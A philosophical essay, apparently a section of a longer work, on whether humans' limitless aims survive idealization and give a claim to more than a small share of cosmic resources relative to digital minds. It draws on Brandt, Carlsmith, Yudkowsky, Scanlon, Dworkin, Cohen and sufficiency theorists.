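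Shantideva asked how the buddhas of the past could have perfected generosity when the world still contained poor people. He answered that perfect generosity is the willingness to give everything away, which a person can have even if poverty never ends. By this standard, a small share is no obstacle to a bodhisattva. Letting digital minds have most of the galaxies, if they would benefit more, could even be an act of the generosity the path requires.

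Christians can also leave the completion of the work to God. Paul wrote that he had planted and his colleague Apollos had watered, but God had made things grow. Fedorov accepted that God could raise the dead without human help, but took little comfort from this because he believed that if people failed to unite in the task, God would save only the elect and punish the rest eternally. According to Vox Nova, he read the biblical prophecies of judgment as warnings, like Jonah's prophecy to Nineveh, whose people repented and were spared. He therefore had an unusually strong reason to insist that humans keep enough resources to do the work themselves. About a dozen Earths would be enough to house the resurrected dead at today's population density.

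## Would idealized humans keep these aims?

Fedorov insisted that people raise the dead themselves partly because he believed that God would otherwise save only a few and punish the rest forever. If he had become convinced that this was false, he might have left the work to God, or he might have wanted to do it just as much. If he would have given up the aim after learning more, the fact that a small share would frustrate it is a poor reason to object to that share. The objection therefore assumes that people would keep their limitless aims after *idealization*, the imaginary process of informing people fully and letting them think things through.

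### Ways to idealize a person

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test called "cognitive psychotherapy". Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that a person undergoing it brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Nobody may influence them with prestige, moral language, rewards or relaxation techniques, since these could pass on someone else's values. A desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. The test applies to things people want for their own sake, but it doesn't measure whether those things are worth wanting. A man who wants ten thousand galaxies has a rational desire if he would still want them after repeatedly picturing what it would be like to own them.

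Ideal-adviser theories appeal to what a fully informed version of a person would want for their ordinary self. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her fully informed self would know this and would want her to marry someone else or nobody.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls such theories unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs his reasons. To compare possible lives, the adviser seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. If the adviser lives them one after another and remembers them all, the memories change the later lives. Someone who remembers being a billionaire can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has known nothing else. If the adviser forgets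 each life before starting the next, they may judge the same life differently at different times. The post replies that this is a problem only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard we don't apply to any other judge.

That reply seems good enough here. Sobel's problem is also less serious for an aim like filling the galaxies with people, because those who have that aim don't expect to experience the result.

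Connie Rosati's objection is harder to set aside. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change someone so much that they no longer care about the same things, and it is then unclear why the ordinary person should listen to their informed self. For example, a missionary's fully informed self might have lost all interest in religion. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be are among their motives, so the informed self can take them into account when giving advice. But if one of the missionary's ideals is to be faithful, it isn't obvious how much weight an informed self with no interest in religion should give it.

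Brandt, Sobel and Rosati wrote about individuals, but Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a version for the whole species as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Roughly, the AI should find out what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and "had grown up farther together". In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so in one clear sense Fred wants box B.

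In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act where people's idealized wishes agree, weighing how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. He would also require more agreement to steer humanity into one particular future than to rule one out. Under these rules, a minority who wanted humans to fill every reachable galaxy probably couldn't bring that about, because it is one particular future, but they might be able to stop everyone else from making it impossible. Later in the same essay, he decides that these rules may not belong in the AI's starting instructions.

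### Why limitless desires might fade

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) taught that the wealth people need by nature is limited and easy to obtain, while the wealth they want because of empty opinions has no limit. A drink ends thirst, but the desire for crowns and public statues, an ancient commentator's example of an empty desire, has no such end because it comes from a mistake about what makes life good. Epicurus also held that infinite time contains no more pleasure than finite time for someone who understands the limits of pleasure. If he was right, many of the people who told researchers that they would ideally live forever would, on reflection, be content with a finite life.

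But this follows from his own theory that pleasure reaches its maximum once pain and want are gone, and can only vary after that. Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds, with joys more intense than any human brain can produce, would be counterexamples. The theory is also of little use to someone who cares about the lives of distant strangers and not about their own pleasure.

Brandt's account is more psychological. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, describes four kinds of desire that Brandt considered mistaken. Some rest on false beliefs. Others come from advertising or culture instead of experience, as when people look down on a job they might enjoy. Others generalize from an unusual case, like a fear of all dogs after one bite. The last kind comes from severe early deprivation. Someone who grew up poor may crave wealth, someone who grew up powerless may crave power, and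 a neglected child may grow into an adult who can't get enough attention. Such cravings may well be limitless, because present success can't change the past deprivation they respond to. Brandt thought that a person who understood this vividly enough would lose them.

Piper doubts that reflection would remove these desires. Reflecting on childhood poverty may give a rich person one more reason to be proud of their money, and some desires are too deep in a person's character for anything to remove. Brandt accepted that his test would count a desire as rational if people had learned it too firmly in childhood to lose it. Sennett objects that this makes an alcoholic's craving rational if he keeps drinking after losing his family, friends and job. Sennett suggests that when facts have no effect on a desire, we might call it neither rational nor irrational. That seems right for a tycoon who knows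 exactly why he wants another billion and still wants it. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper adds that the test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which isn't the same as separating rational from irrational ones.

Many selfish desires may need no therapy, because limited resources would satisfy them. On an optimistic view, people's wishes for their own lives would use a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, and they would gladly leave the rest for the welfare of other minds. A person who wants the remaining galaxies to hold as many happy minds as possible still has a linear aim, though the optimistic view is often taken to show that idealized humans would be easy to satisfy. The small share satisfies such a person only because their aim is impersonal.

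### Why reflection might remove limits

Reflection could also turn satiable aims into limitless ones, because people tend to neglect numbers, a mistake that idealization ought to correct. In the study where people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, each person saw only one of the figures. They may have pictured a single bird in trouble and put a price on saving it. None of them had concluded that the other 198,000 birds were worthless, and few would defend that conclusion after seeing all the figures together.

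The same correction applies to worlds. Suppose someone hears of a world with ten billion good lives and values it at 1. They then hear of a second world just like it, so far away that neither affects the other. If they had heard of the second world first, they would have valued it at 1 too. Unless the order matters, each world is worth 1 and the two together are worth 2. Repeating this for 20 billion worlds gives a total value of 20 billion, so a wish that had seemed satiable becomes linear.

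Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes two people who would adopt aims that could absorb far more resources if they understood more, although he uses the examples for a different purpose. Denny plans to buy a $10,000 grand piano instead of giving the money to a charity that prevents malaria, but he would donate it if he vividly pictured what saving several lives means. Cindy tries to raise the average well-being of the population, but she would switch to raising the total if she knew more about the odd implications of caring only about the average. In experiments by Caviola and colleagues, people also cared more about total happiness after the researchers prompted them to reflect. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could plausibly make people much more likely to adopt linear views.

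The argument from neglect of numbers doesn't go quite that far by itself. It assumes separability, so someone who values variety can reply that the second world is worth less because the first already exists. Correcting the neglect also only requires larger numbers to count for more, not to count in proportion. Someone who offers $80 for 2,000 birds and $240 for 200,000 is no longer ignoring the numbers, but their concern grows much more slowly than the number of birds. And most people would refuse to stake a utopia in our solar system on a tiny chance of something vastly larger even if they knew all the figures, which is hard to explain as an oversight.

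The argument applies to any world of good lives, whoever lives there, and this matters more for the small share. Someone who decides that distance and order are irrelevant will find it harder to insist that biology is relevant. So the reasoning that makes an aim linear also tends to make it impersonal. Policy C, in which digital minds get 99.99%, serves impersonal aims well. The objection depends on people who correct their neglect of numbers but still strongly prefer their own kind. This combination is consistent, since a patriot can think it exactly twice as good to save twice as many compatriots. But the preference would need a basis other than the argument about numbers.

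Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear aims of any kind as in the population at large. If all those altruists have linear aims, then one person in ten has a linear aim. That is just enough to lower policy C's average score to 90%, if every one of those aims could be served only with human-held resources. But digital minds could serve many of the altruists' aims, so the effect would be smaller.

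### No single idealized self

Carlsmith discusses the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. His main difficulty with it is that there are many ways to idealize someone, and they could produce selves with different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her idealized self may want only a comfortable life for itself if it has read the book, but may want to fill the galaxies with happy people if it hasn't. She can't find out which self is right by gathering more facts, since both could know all the same facts about the world outside the book.

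Full information would also require a mind far larger than ours. Carlsmith pictures "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith might choose to create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe prefers intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an idealized wish to the person as they are now. He thinks we should be much slower to carry out a distant wish than to heed a distant warning.

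Letting people choose how they are idealized may not solve the problem, because they may be torn about that too. Asking which method their idealized self would choose is circular, since we would first need a method to idealize them. Many methods would also produce people who endorse the method used on them. Carlsmith points out that if someone brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, you might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment you learned what matters.

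A comment under the LessWrong post on Sobel quotes a more basic doubt from the philosopher David Enoch. We put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to change the battery. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things valuable, it is unclear why improved attitudes should count for more than the person's current ones.

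Carlsmith thinks reflection can still rule out some aims. He is confident that hardly any plausible idealized version of himself would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to that. A wish for humans to settle every galaxy is harder to rule out, because we can easily imagine two well-informed, sensible versions of the same person disagreeing about it.

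Forethought reaches a similar conclusion by listing "free parameters", questions that different people could answer differently after reflection without anyone making an error. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Another free parameter is the exact mathematical form of diminishing returns, on which the value of the small share depends. In the worked example, changing the curve from a logarithm to a square root cut the share's value from half of the whole to 1%. If no fact determines which curve a person should adopt, there is also no fact about what the small share is worth to their idealized self.

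Forethought argues that people agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good because these are useful for almost any purpose, and because we have done very little moral reflection so far. With more reflection their views could diverge, as two people who set out from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Objective moral truths, if there are any, might bring their views back together. But Forethought suspects that most people would find such truths alien, and that many would avoid learning them or would learn them and carry on as before.

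Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks how to combine the rankings of idealized advisers who still disagree. The choice of method could matter a great deal to the case for a small share. Simple majority rule could leave a few people with limitless aims without influence, but a method based partly on how much each person stood to lose might not.

Some people would refuse open-ended reflection. Forethought expects that they might accept only a process that can't question certain commitments, such as a religion, environmentalism or an overriding concern for biological humans. Politicians similarly choose advisers to help them carry out their worldview, not to challenge it. A believer who reflected like this would keep a limitless mission, but only because the process couldn't question it. Premise 4 says that idealized humans would keep these aims, and a mission kept this way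 supports it much less than one that survived an honest examination.

Others might reflect freely and then reject the result. Forethought gives the example of a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought you would no longer see why your partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's. Most people would buy the present anyway. It might not help if your wiser self explained the reasoning, just as it would be hard to convince a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC that online privacy matters. Carlsmith thinks people are entitled to reject their idealized selves' conclusions. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self. By the same reasoning, someone may go on wanting 20 billion galaxies even if their idealized self would be content with one,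 or the other way round.

### Testing the five aims

There is no agreed method for idealizing a person's aims, but nearly every version involves removing false beliefs, examining where a desire came from, and comparing the desire with the person's other values. The table applies these three steps to the limitless form of each aim.

| Limitless aim | Does it rest on a false belief? | Does it come from deprivation or rivalry? | Does it fit the holder's other values? |
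|---|---|---|---|
| Humans expand without end | Often, that expansion can go on forever or that safety requires it | Partly, from fear of scarcity | Poorly, if they also want one connected civilization |
| As many descendants as possible | Often, that distant descendants continue oneself | Sometimes, from rivalry between families or peoples | Poorly, if they want to know their children |
| Ever larger projects | Sometimes, that only size makes a project hard | Often, from rivalry | Fairly well |
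| Religious missions without end | Depends on whether the religion is true | Sometimes, from rivalry between faiths | Varies with the tradition |
| As many good lives as possible | Not if the holder counts every kind of mind | Rarely | Well, except for the gambles it recommends |

The wish for humans to expand weakens considerably when people learn the relevant facts. A few settlements give nearly all the safety that expansion can offer, and the number of reachable galaxies is finite even if humans keep them all. Someone who wants expansion only to relieve crowding should lose interest once room is plentiful. No fact refutes the view that it is good in itself for humans to live in every galaxy they can reach. But people who hold this view and also want humanity to remain a single civilization must give up one wish or the other, because the expansion of the universe will cut off distant colonies.

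The wish for as many descendants as possible seems the least likely of these aims to survive idealization. An ancestor's average genetic contribution falls to about one part in a million after 20 generations, which weakens the view some people hold that their descendants are a continuation of themselves. The wish also fits badly with what parents usually want from parenthood. A father of 10,000 could give each child only about one minute a week, even if he spent all his time on them. The wish for a family one can love and a line that doesn't die out seems likely to survive, and a small share can satisfy both parts of it. A person could still want the largest possible number of descendants after considering all this, just as some people want the largest possible stamp collection.

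Great projects show that an aim with a bad origin can still be worth keeping. The United States went to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union. That rivalry ended decades ago, and people who have no interest in it still admire the landing. A desire passes Brandt's test if it would survive a person's understanding of its origin, and a love of exploration could pass easily. The wish for new and difficult things to do looks robust, and though it may never end, it doesn't need ever more resources. The wish for each project to be *bigger* than the last is more doubtful. Some people who have it want to be ahead of somebody, and others assume, often wrongly, that a larger project must be harder.

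Testing whether a religious mission depends on false beliefs requires taking a position on the religion. If Christianity is true, a fully informed Christian will keep the mission and will also know how far God means to complete it. If Christianity is false, the mission loses its factual basis, but the aim may survive. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Fred, whose people believe that they can become celestial beings of pure energy. Fred hopes to become one who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's hope of being free from hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that there are no celestial beings. Fedorov's aim might last in the same way. If he learned that the information needed to rebuild most of the dead was gone for good, he might give up on raising them but still feel that the living owe them something. Remembering the dead, or finishing what they started, would require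 far less than a galaxy's resources.

Concern for as many good lives as possible is the best candidate for an aim that is both robust and limitless. It doesn't depend on a hunger for status or a deprived childhood, and reflecting on numbers mostly strengthens it. Its worst problem is that it favors gambles that nearly everyone rejects, so some people would give it an upper limit when they noticed the conflict. But policy C frustrates this aim only if the holder counts human lives alone or expects digital minds to waste their share. Doubts about whether digital minds can feel are factual, and full information would settle them. Counting only human lives is a matter of values, so learning more facts might not change it. But many people would probably stop doing so after vivid acquaintance with digital minds that were funny, affectionate and afraid of death, for the same reason that Denny doesn't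 buy the piano.

The aims most likely to survive idealization are therefore mostly ones that digital minds can serve, or that can be satisfied forever with few resources. The main exception is valuing human lives as such, in proportion to their number. Reflection can proceed in so many ways that some idealized people would surely have this aim, but nothing in the case for idealization suggests that most would.

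### Selection without endorsement

Most of humanity's resources could end up serving limitless aims even if hardly anyone would endorse those aims on reflection. Suppose wealth earns 5% a year, and patient people, who start with 1% of it, reinvest everything they earn. Everyone else spends two-fifths of their return, so their wealth grows by 3% a year. The patient group will own half of all wealth after about 240 years and 99% after about 480. If they started with only a millionth, they would still own half after about 720 years.

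Forethought stresses that patient people can be selfish or hold misguided ideologies. A man who wants a billion shrines to himself has as much reason to save as a philanthropist does. Saving also shifts wealth slowly. If people divided up the galaxies 30 years from now, the patient group's share of wealth in the example would have grown from 1% to only about 1.8%. Trade could shift wealth much faster, since impatient people might sell their claims to distant galaxies for something they could enjoy at once.

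Population growth can have a similar effect. A community that doubles every generation and whose children stay in it will eventually outnumber its neighbors, even if its members have never considered how many descendants they want. Ideas also compete, and those that discourage questioning have an advantage over those that invite it. Forethought worries that such forces could shape the long-term future so strongly that nobody would really choose it.

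Selection can also favor limits. The Latter-day Saints once defended polygamy as a religious duty. In 1890, under intense pressure from the United States government, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that they should give it up, and most members now disapprove of it. If outside pressure can change what a religious community sincerely believes about marriage, it could also lead people to be content with 0.01% of the universe. Their contentment would not show that the share was enough for the people who first agreed to it.

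Suppose that after a thousand years, nearly everyone who owns anything is descended from savers, settlers and large families, and nearly all of them want more galaxies. They would probably approve of the process that produced them, much as a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips approves of the brainwashing. They might well put pressure on any agreement to keep humans at a small share. But their wishes would be poor evidence of what people alive today would want if they thought it through.

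## Does a frustrated aim give a claim to more resources?

Someone who still wants 20 billion galaxies after reflecting for a thousand years may not be mistaken, but it doesn't follow that anyone should give them the galaxies. The objection to the small share also needs its fifth premise, that frustrating such an aim gives other people a reason to divide the resources differently.

### The man and his monument

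Scanlon (1975) argued in *Preference and urgency* that how much people want something is a poor guide to how much help they can ask for. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than he wants to eat well, but he has a weaker claim to strangers' help with the monument than he would have to their help with food, even if both would cost them the same.

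Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help because the project matters so much to him. He also admits that the reasons for judging claims by an objective standard, rather than by people's own preferences, seem inconclusive and possibly circular. Still, his verdict is hard to reject. Suppose a people lived on rations for generations to build starships. Their sacrifice would show they were sincere, but it wouldn't make their request for another million galaxies as urgent as a request for food or a digital mind's request not to be deleted.

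The monument has also come up in arguments about whether to give poor people cash or goods such as food. Bruenig (2013) strongly disagrees with Scanlon's argument in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*. But someone who agrees with Scanlon can still give the man cash, because his hunger can be the reason for helping him even if he is free to spend the money on the monument. The small share is like cash in this respect, since humans could spend it on starships or shrines.

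In a later lecture, *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) accepts that success in worthwhile aims is a large part of what makes a life go well. But he doubts that we owe it to strangers to make their lives go as well as possible. In his view, we must avoid harming or interfering with them, and must help in particular ways, such as relieving pain, when this doesn't take a great sacrifice. Friends and relatives may have reason to do more, for example to help someone become an artist even if an easier career would make for a better life.

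Scanlon also describes people who work to save Venice. They do it for the sake of Venice, and it would be odd for a rich benefactor to save the city as a favor to them. People who want humans to settle distant galaxies presumably think the settlements would be good, and not just good for the people who want them. If they are right, everyone has some reason to support the project, whether or not anyone would be disappointed without it. Otherwise, their disappointment is a weak reason to give them galaxies. So they need to persuade others that it matters that humans, rather than digital minds, live there.

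A frustrated aim may not always make a person's life worse. Scanlon thinks that someone who wants a distant star to contain certain elements gains nothing if it does, unless they are an astronomer whose life's work depends on it. Similarly, an engineer who spent decades building starships would lose a great deal if the ships never left, much more than someone who stayed at home and only hoped they would.

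### Expensive tastes

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem under the name of expensive tastes. If justice required everyone to be equally well off, people who are miserable without champagne would be entitled to more money than people who are happy with beer, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts.

*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen 1989) recounts John Rawls's example of two people, one satisfied with milk, bread and beans and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls thought the second person has no claim of justice to extra resources, because citizens can take responsibility for their aims. By this reasoning, people who want to settle galaxies should fit their plans to their fair share.

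Cohen finds Rawls's view of tastes hard to reconcile with his view of effort. Rawls opposes rewarding effort as such, partly because talented people find it easier to try hard and nobody can tell how much of their effort is due to luck. Yet he holds people fully responsible for their tastes, even though he says only that they have "some part" in forming them. Someone who grew up in a community of starship builders could fairly complain about being held fully responsible for their tastes.

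*What Is Equality?* (Dworkin 1981) proposes equality of resources instead of equality of welfare. In its proposed auction, people with equal purchasing power bid for the available resources, and the result is fair if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24*, the auction is meant to make the value of each share reflect what other people give up by not having it. The settlers could spend all their purchasing power on remote galaxies, but they would start with no more of it than anyone else.

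Two of Dworkin's examples apply closely to limitless aims. In one, Charles hopes that no species will ever become extinct and cares about little else. When the government builds a dam that wipes out a small fish, his hopes would be as well fulfilled as other people's only if he were given a vast sum, which he could spend on lobbying. Dworkin thinks equality entitles Charles to a vote and a chance to argue against the dam, but not to the money. In the other example, Jack believes he could explain the origin of the universe if he had unlimited resources, while Jill has no comparable dream. They have equal resources and enjoy their lives equally. Jack thinks his life is only a small fraction as good as it could be, but that seems no reason to take anything from Jill.

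Dworkin argues more generally that people can reasonably regret having less than their fair share, but not lacking a life that only an unfairly large share could have given them. We therefore have to know what a fair share is before we can tell whether their regret is reasonable. If Dworkin is right, the settlers can't show that 0.01% is unfair by pointing to how much they regret not having more. Cohen replies that a fair share could be one that gives people equal opportunities for welfare, so some facts about people's aims might help determine what share is fair.

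Cohen's view is more generous to people with expensive tastes. He agrees with Dworkin that Louis, who deliberately trains himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs, has no claim to extra resources. But Cohen also describes Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Dworkin would give Paul nothing, because Paul could go fishing as easily as Fred. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography, because he thinks equality should remove disadvantages that come from bad luck, but not those that people choose.

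A child raised to dream of the stars does not choose that dream, just as Paul did not choose his hobby, so Cohen's view may give such a person a claim to more resources. According to *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later decided that even some chosen tastes deserve compensation. He thought it unreasonable to expect people not to develop a taste for something because they judge it valuable. Adults who became convinced that humans should fill the galaxies would then also have a claim. The article objects that this leaves no moral difference between these tastes and the chosen ones that Cohen still refused to subsidize.

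Cohen doesn't count a religious believer's guilt as bad luck if his faith tells him to feel it and he wouldn't choose to be rid of it. In the same way, the man with the monument may ask for help if the monument happens to be expensive, but not if his religion requires him to build it *because* it is expensive. Nor may a collector who wants galaxies because they are hard to get. People who want humans to live in as many galaxies as possible are different, since they would be delighted if galaxies were free. But they would want more even if they had everything. That part of their dissatisfaction comes with the aim and isn't bad luck, although having to compete with digital minds for galaxies might be.

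Any claim the settlers had would also compete with other claims. Cohen wants people to have equal access to all advantages, including resources and welfare. Someone with 12,500 stars, which is an equal part of the small share even on the lowest estimate, seems unlikely to be among the worst off, especially if some digital minds also had expensive aims they never chose.

### Having enough

Sufficiency views require only that everyone have enough. Harry Frankfurt, who defended such a view in 1987, thought that if everyone had enough, it would not matter morally that some had more than others. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, divides this idea into two theses. The positive thesis is that everyone should have enough to avoid various forms of deprivation. The negative thesis is that once everyone does, no further principle of distribution matters, such as equality or extra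 concern for the worse off.

The positive thesis supports giving humanity a small share because that share can fully satisfy it. If humans have security, health, freedom and great wealth, a sufficientarian can't object that digital minds have 9,999 times as much. If having enough also requires being able to pursue one's main aims, the thesis could justify giving the settlers ships and somewhere to go. But if "enough" meant as many galaxies as the settlers wanted, the principle would set no limit on their claim and would no longer be about sufficiency.

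Sufficiency doesn't support the 0.01% figure, though. A person needs a fixed amount, so the human fraction could shrink as the total grew. If one comfortable moon each were enough, humans would have no claim based on sufficiency to the other stars that policy C would give them.

The usual objection is that these views ignore everything above the threshold. Suppose two groups both live splendidly and must divide 20 billion empty galaxies. If one takes a single galaxy and the other takes the rest, the negative thesis implies that the split raises no issue of justice, which seems wrong. Casal thinks that sufficiency views without supplementary principles face decisive objections when applied within a generation. She also explains why some people apply them across generations, and mentions the thought that it would be odd to care whether individuals in another galaxy were better off than us.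 The example is meant to show that equality matters little at a distance, but it is less reassuring when we are deciding who gets the other galaxy.

Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, answers the objection by setting the threshold at the point where the values relevant to justice are completely fulfilled. Freedom from hunger, for example, can be completely fulfilled, because a person who is never hungry can't have more of it. If all the relevant values are like this, nothing above the threshold matters to justice, so it isn't a mistake to ignore what happens there. But it is hard to show that they are all like this. Someone who thinks unclaimed galaxies should be divided fairly, however rich the parties are, will say that Nielsen has left out a value.

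A milder version makes the claims of people above the threshold much weaker but doesn't remove them. The settlers would then have a weak claim to more galaxies. But so would every digital mind above the threshold, and any digital mind below it would have a much stronger one.

### Does efficiency give super-beneficiaries a claim?

If wanting a great deal doesn't entitle humans to more resources, being able to enjoy a great deal may not entitle super-beneficiaries to more either. Shulman and Bostrom warn that even if we reject utilitarianism, super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources. A state that distributed support according to how much it helped recipients might fund a year of a digital mind's life rather than a day of a human's.

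Welfarists judge distributions by well-being alone, but they can disagree about whether efficiency strengthens a claim to resources. Those who want the largest total well-being give everything to the most efficient users, while those who want everyone to be equally well off give more to people who get less well-being from each unit.

The table compares these views with equality of resources. It assumes that there are eight billion humans, that each digital mind gets 1,000 times as much well-being as a human from the same resources, and that well-being is proportional to resources.

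| Number of digital minds | Human share for the largest total | Human share for equal welfare | Human share for equal resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 80 trillion | 0% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 80 quadrillion | 0% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

Under both kinds of equality, digital minds get most of the resources only because there are so many of them. Their efficiency either makes no difference or counts against them. Cohen's example of Jude, who needs unusually little money to be happy but has lately developed a taste for bullfights, supports this. Cohen would let him have the money to travel to Spain, but thinks it reasonable for him to accept somewhat less than the normal income because he gets so much welfare out of what he has. Cohen wouldn't reduce Jude's share to the minimum he needs to be happy, just as he would give a wheelchair to a cheerful disabled person who could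 be happy without one. A super-beneficiary could therefore be entitled to a decent share of resources, but its greater enjoyment of them wouldn't entitle it to an extra-large one.

For a welfarist who cares about satisfying preferences, limitless aims can give humans a strong claim to resources, but only if those resources have no better use and there is no reason to create more minds. Suppose that digital minds want only that at least fourteen stars exist. They already have all they want, so they would gain nothing from owning galaxies, while the settlers would gain from every one. If the welfarist cares only about those who already exist, the settlers should get nearly everything. If creating new satisfied minds also makes the world better, the galaxies should go to creating them instead.

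A resource egalitarian has to decide who is in the auction. If the division takes place when there are eight billion humans and one billion digital minds, humans get eight-ninths of the resources. If it takes place after digital minds have copied themselves for a year, humans may get almost nothing. It seems unfair for a group to increase its share by multiplying just before the division, so an egalitarian might make copies live on their originals' share. That would greatly reduce the digital minds' claim, and it would also prevent humans with large families from demanding more.

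On a sufficientarian view, a digital mind that can live superbly on a little electricity soon has enough, and it can't claim a galaxy on the grounds that it would be even happier with one. But there may be no limit to the number of such minds. Unless society had restricted copying beforehand, a sufficientarian might have to take resources from humans who had more than enough until every digital mind had enough or the surplus ran out.

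So only a welfarist who maximizes total well-being, including that of minds that don't exist yet, thinks efficiency alone entitles digital minds to 99.99% of the resources. On the other views, digital minds could be entitled to a very large share if they are numerous or if many of them are in need. If they are few and comfortable, they have no more right to the remaining galaxies on those views than humans have.

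### Asking for more and giving up what one has

So far, the settlers have been asking for more resources. But if humans already controlled all the resources, policy C would require them to hand over 99.99%, and the settlers could say they were being asked to give up their property.

Owners don't have to show that their aims are urgent. Louis may spend his own money on claret, and the man who wants a monument may build it with his own savings. If humans rightfully owned the reachable universe, any theory that forbids taking what belongs to others would forbid imposing policy C on them, even if digital minds could make far better use of the galaxies.

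This complaint is stronger than a request for help, but it has little to do with limitless aims. Someone who would be content with one moon has as much right to their property as someone who wants every galaxy. The aim affects how much the owner loses and whether they would agree to give anything up. Suppose eight billion people owned equal shares of the reachable stars, which by the lowest estimate would be 125 million stars each. Most might gladly keep 12,500 and give away the rest, but they would have no right to give away anyone else's. If one person in ten refused to part with any, humanity would keep about 10% of the stars.

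Humans probably don't own the galaxies, however. Controlling all the rockets doesn't make someone the owner of every place a rocket could go. John Locke thought people could take unowned resources if they left "enough and as good" for others. Taking everything would fail that test if digital minds wanted galaxies too. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) points out that Dworkin doesn't rely on Locke's condition, because he doesn't assume there will be enough to go round. And if digital minds make the astronomical wealth possible, as Shulman and Bostrom expect, humans could hardly claim all of it as the product of their own work.

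Even rightful owners may have to give up property to those in need. Casal quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in need may lawfully take another's property to survive, and Thomas Hobbes, who blamed war on people who keep what they don't need but others do. Humans with spare galaxies would have a poor excuse for refusing resources to digital minds that needed them to go on living. Their refusal would be much easier to defend if the digital minds were already comfortable and could merely enjoy the galaxies more.

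Humans could also avoid the claims of digital minds by never creating them. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would outweigh their own. People with limitless aims may find this attractive, since nobody would have to give anything up. It could be defended on the grounds that morality concerns only people who already exist, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that we would then also have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

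If digital minds controlled the galaxies instead, the settlers would be in the same position as the man with the monument. They could ask for what they needed to live well, but their wish for ever more galaxies would give them at most a weak claim. They would be in a better position if digital minds had promised them 0.01% in return for giving up their chance of keeping everything. They could then demand that share because it was promised, whatever they wanted it for.

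## Trades and arrangements that could serve growing aims

People with no claim to more galaxies can try to buy some, pool their resources with others who want the same thing, or ask digital minds to use part of the other 99.99% in ways that humans care about. None of these methods needs a much larger human share, but each works only for some aims.

### Buying from people who have enough

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group has a 50% chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 50 to each. But the ecologists care more about big animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could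 therefore remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least. Tomasik supposes both groups would value this deal at about 60.

The deal works because both groups have diminishing returns and can satisfy their most important wishes first. Trade can also work if only one side has diminishing returns. On the lowest estimate of the small share (0.01% of all resources), each of eight billion people would have 12,500 stars. Suppose 99 people in 100 would be content with 125 stars and would sell the rest for things they prefer, such as a house by the sea on Earth. The hundredth person could buy those stars and own about 1.24 million. That is about 1% of what each person would get if the whole reachable universe were divided equally among them, up from 0.01%. If only one person in 10,000 wanted more than 125 stars, that person could have almost as many as in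 the equal division.

Such people would still do 10,000 times better under policy A, where humans keep everything, if they could buy out their neighbors there too. But their shortage of stars would no longer be due to people who had little use for them.

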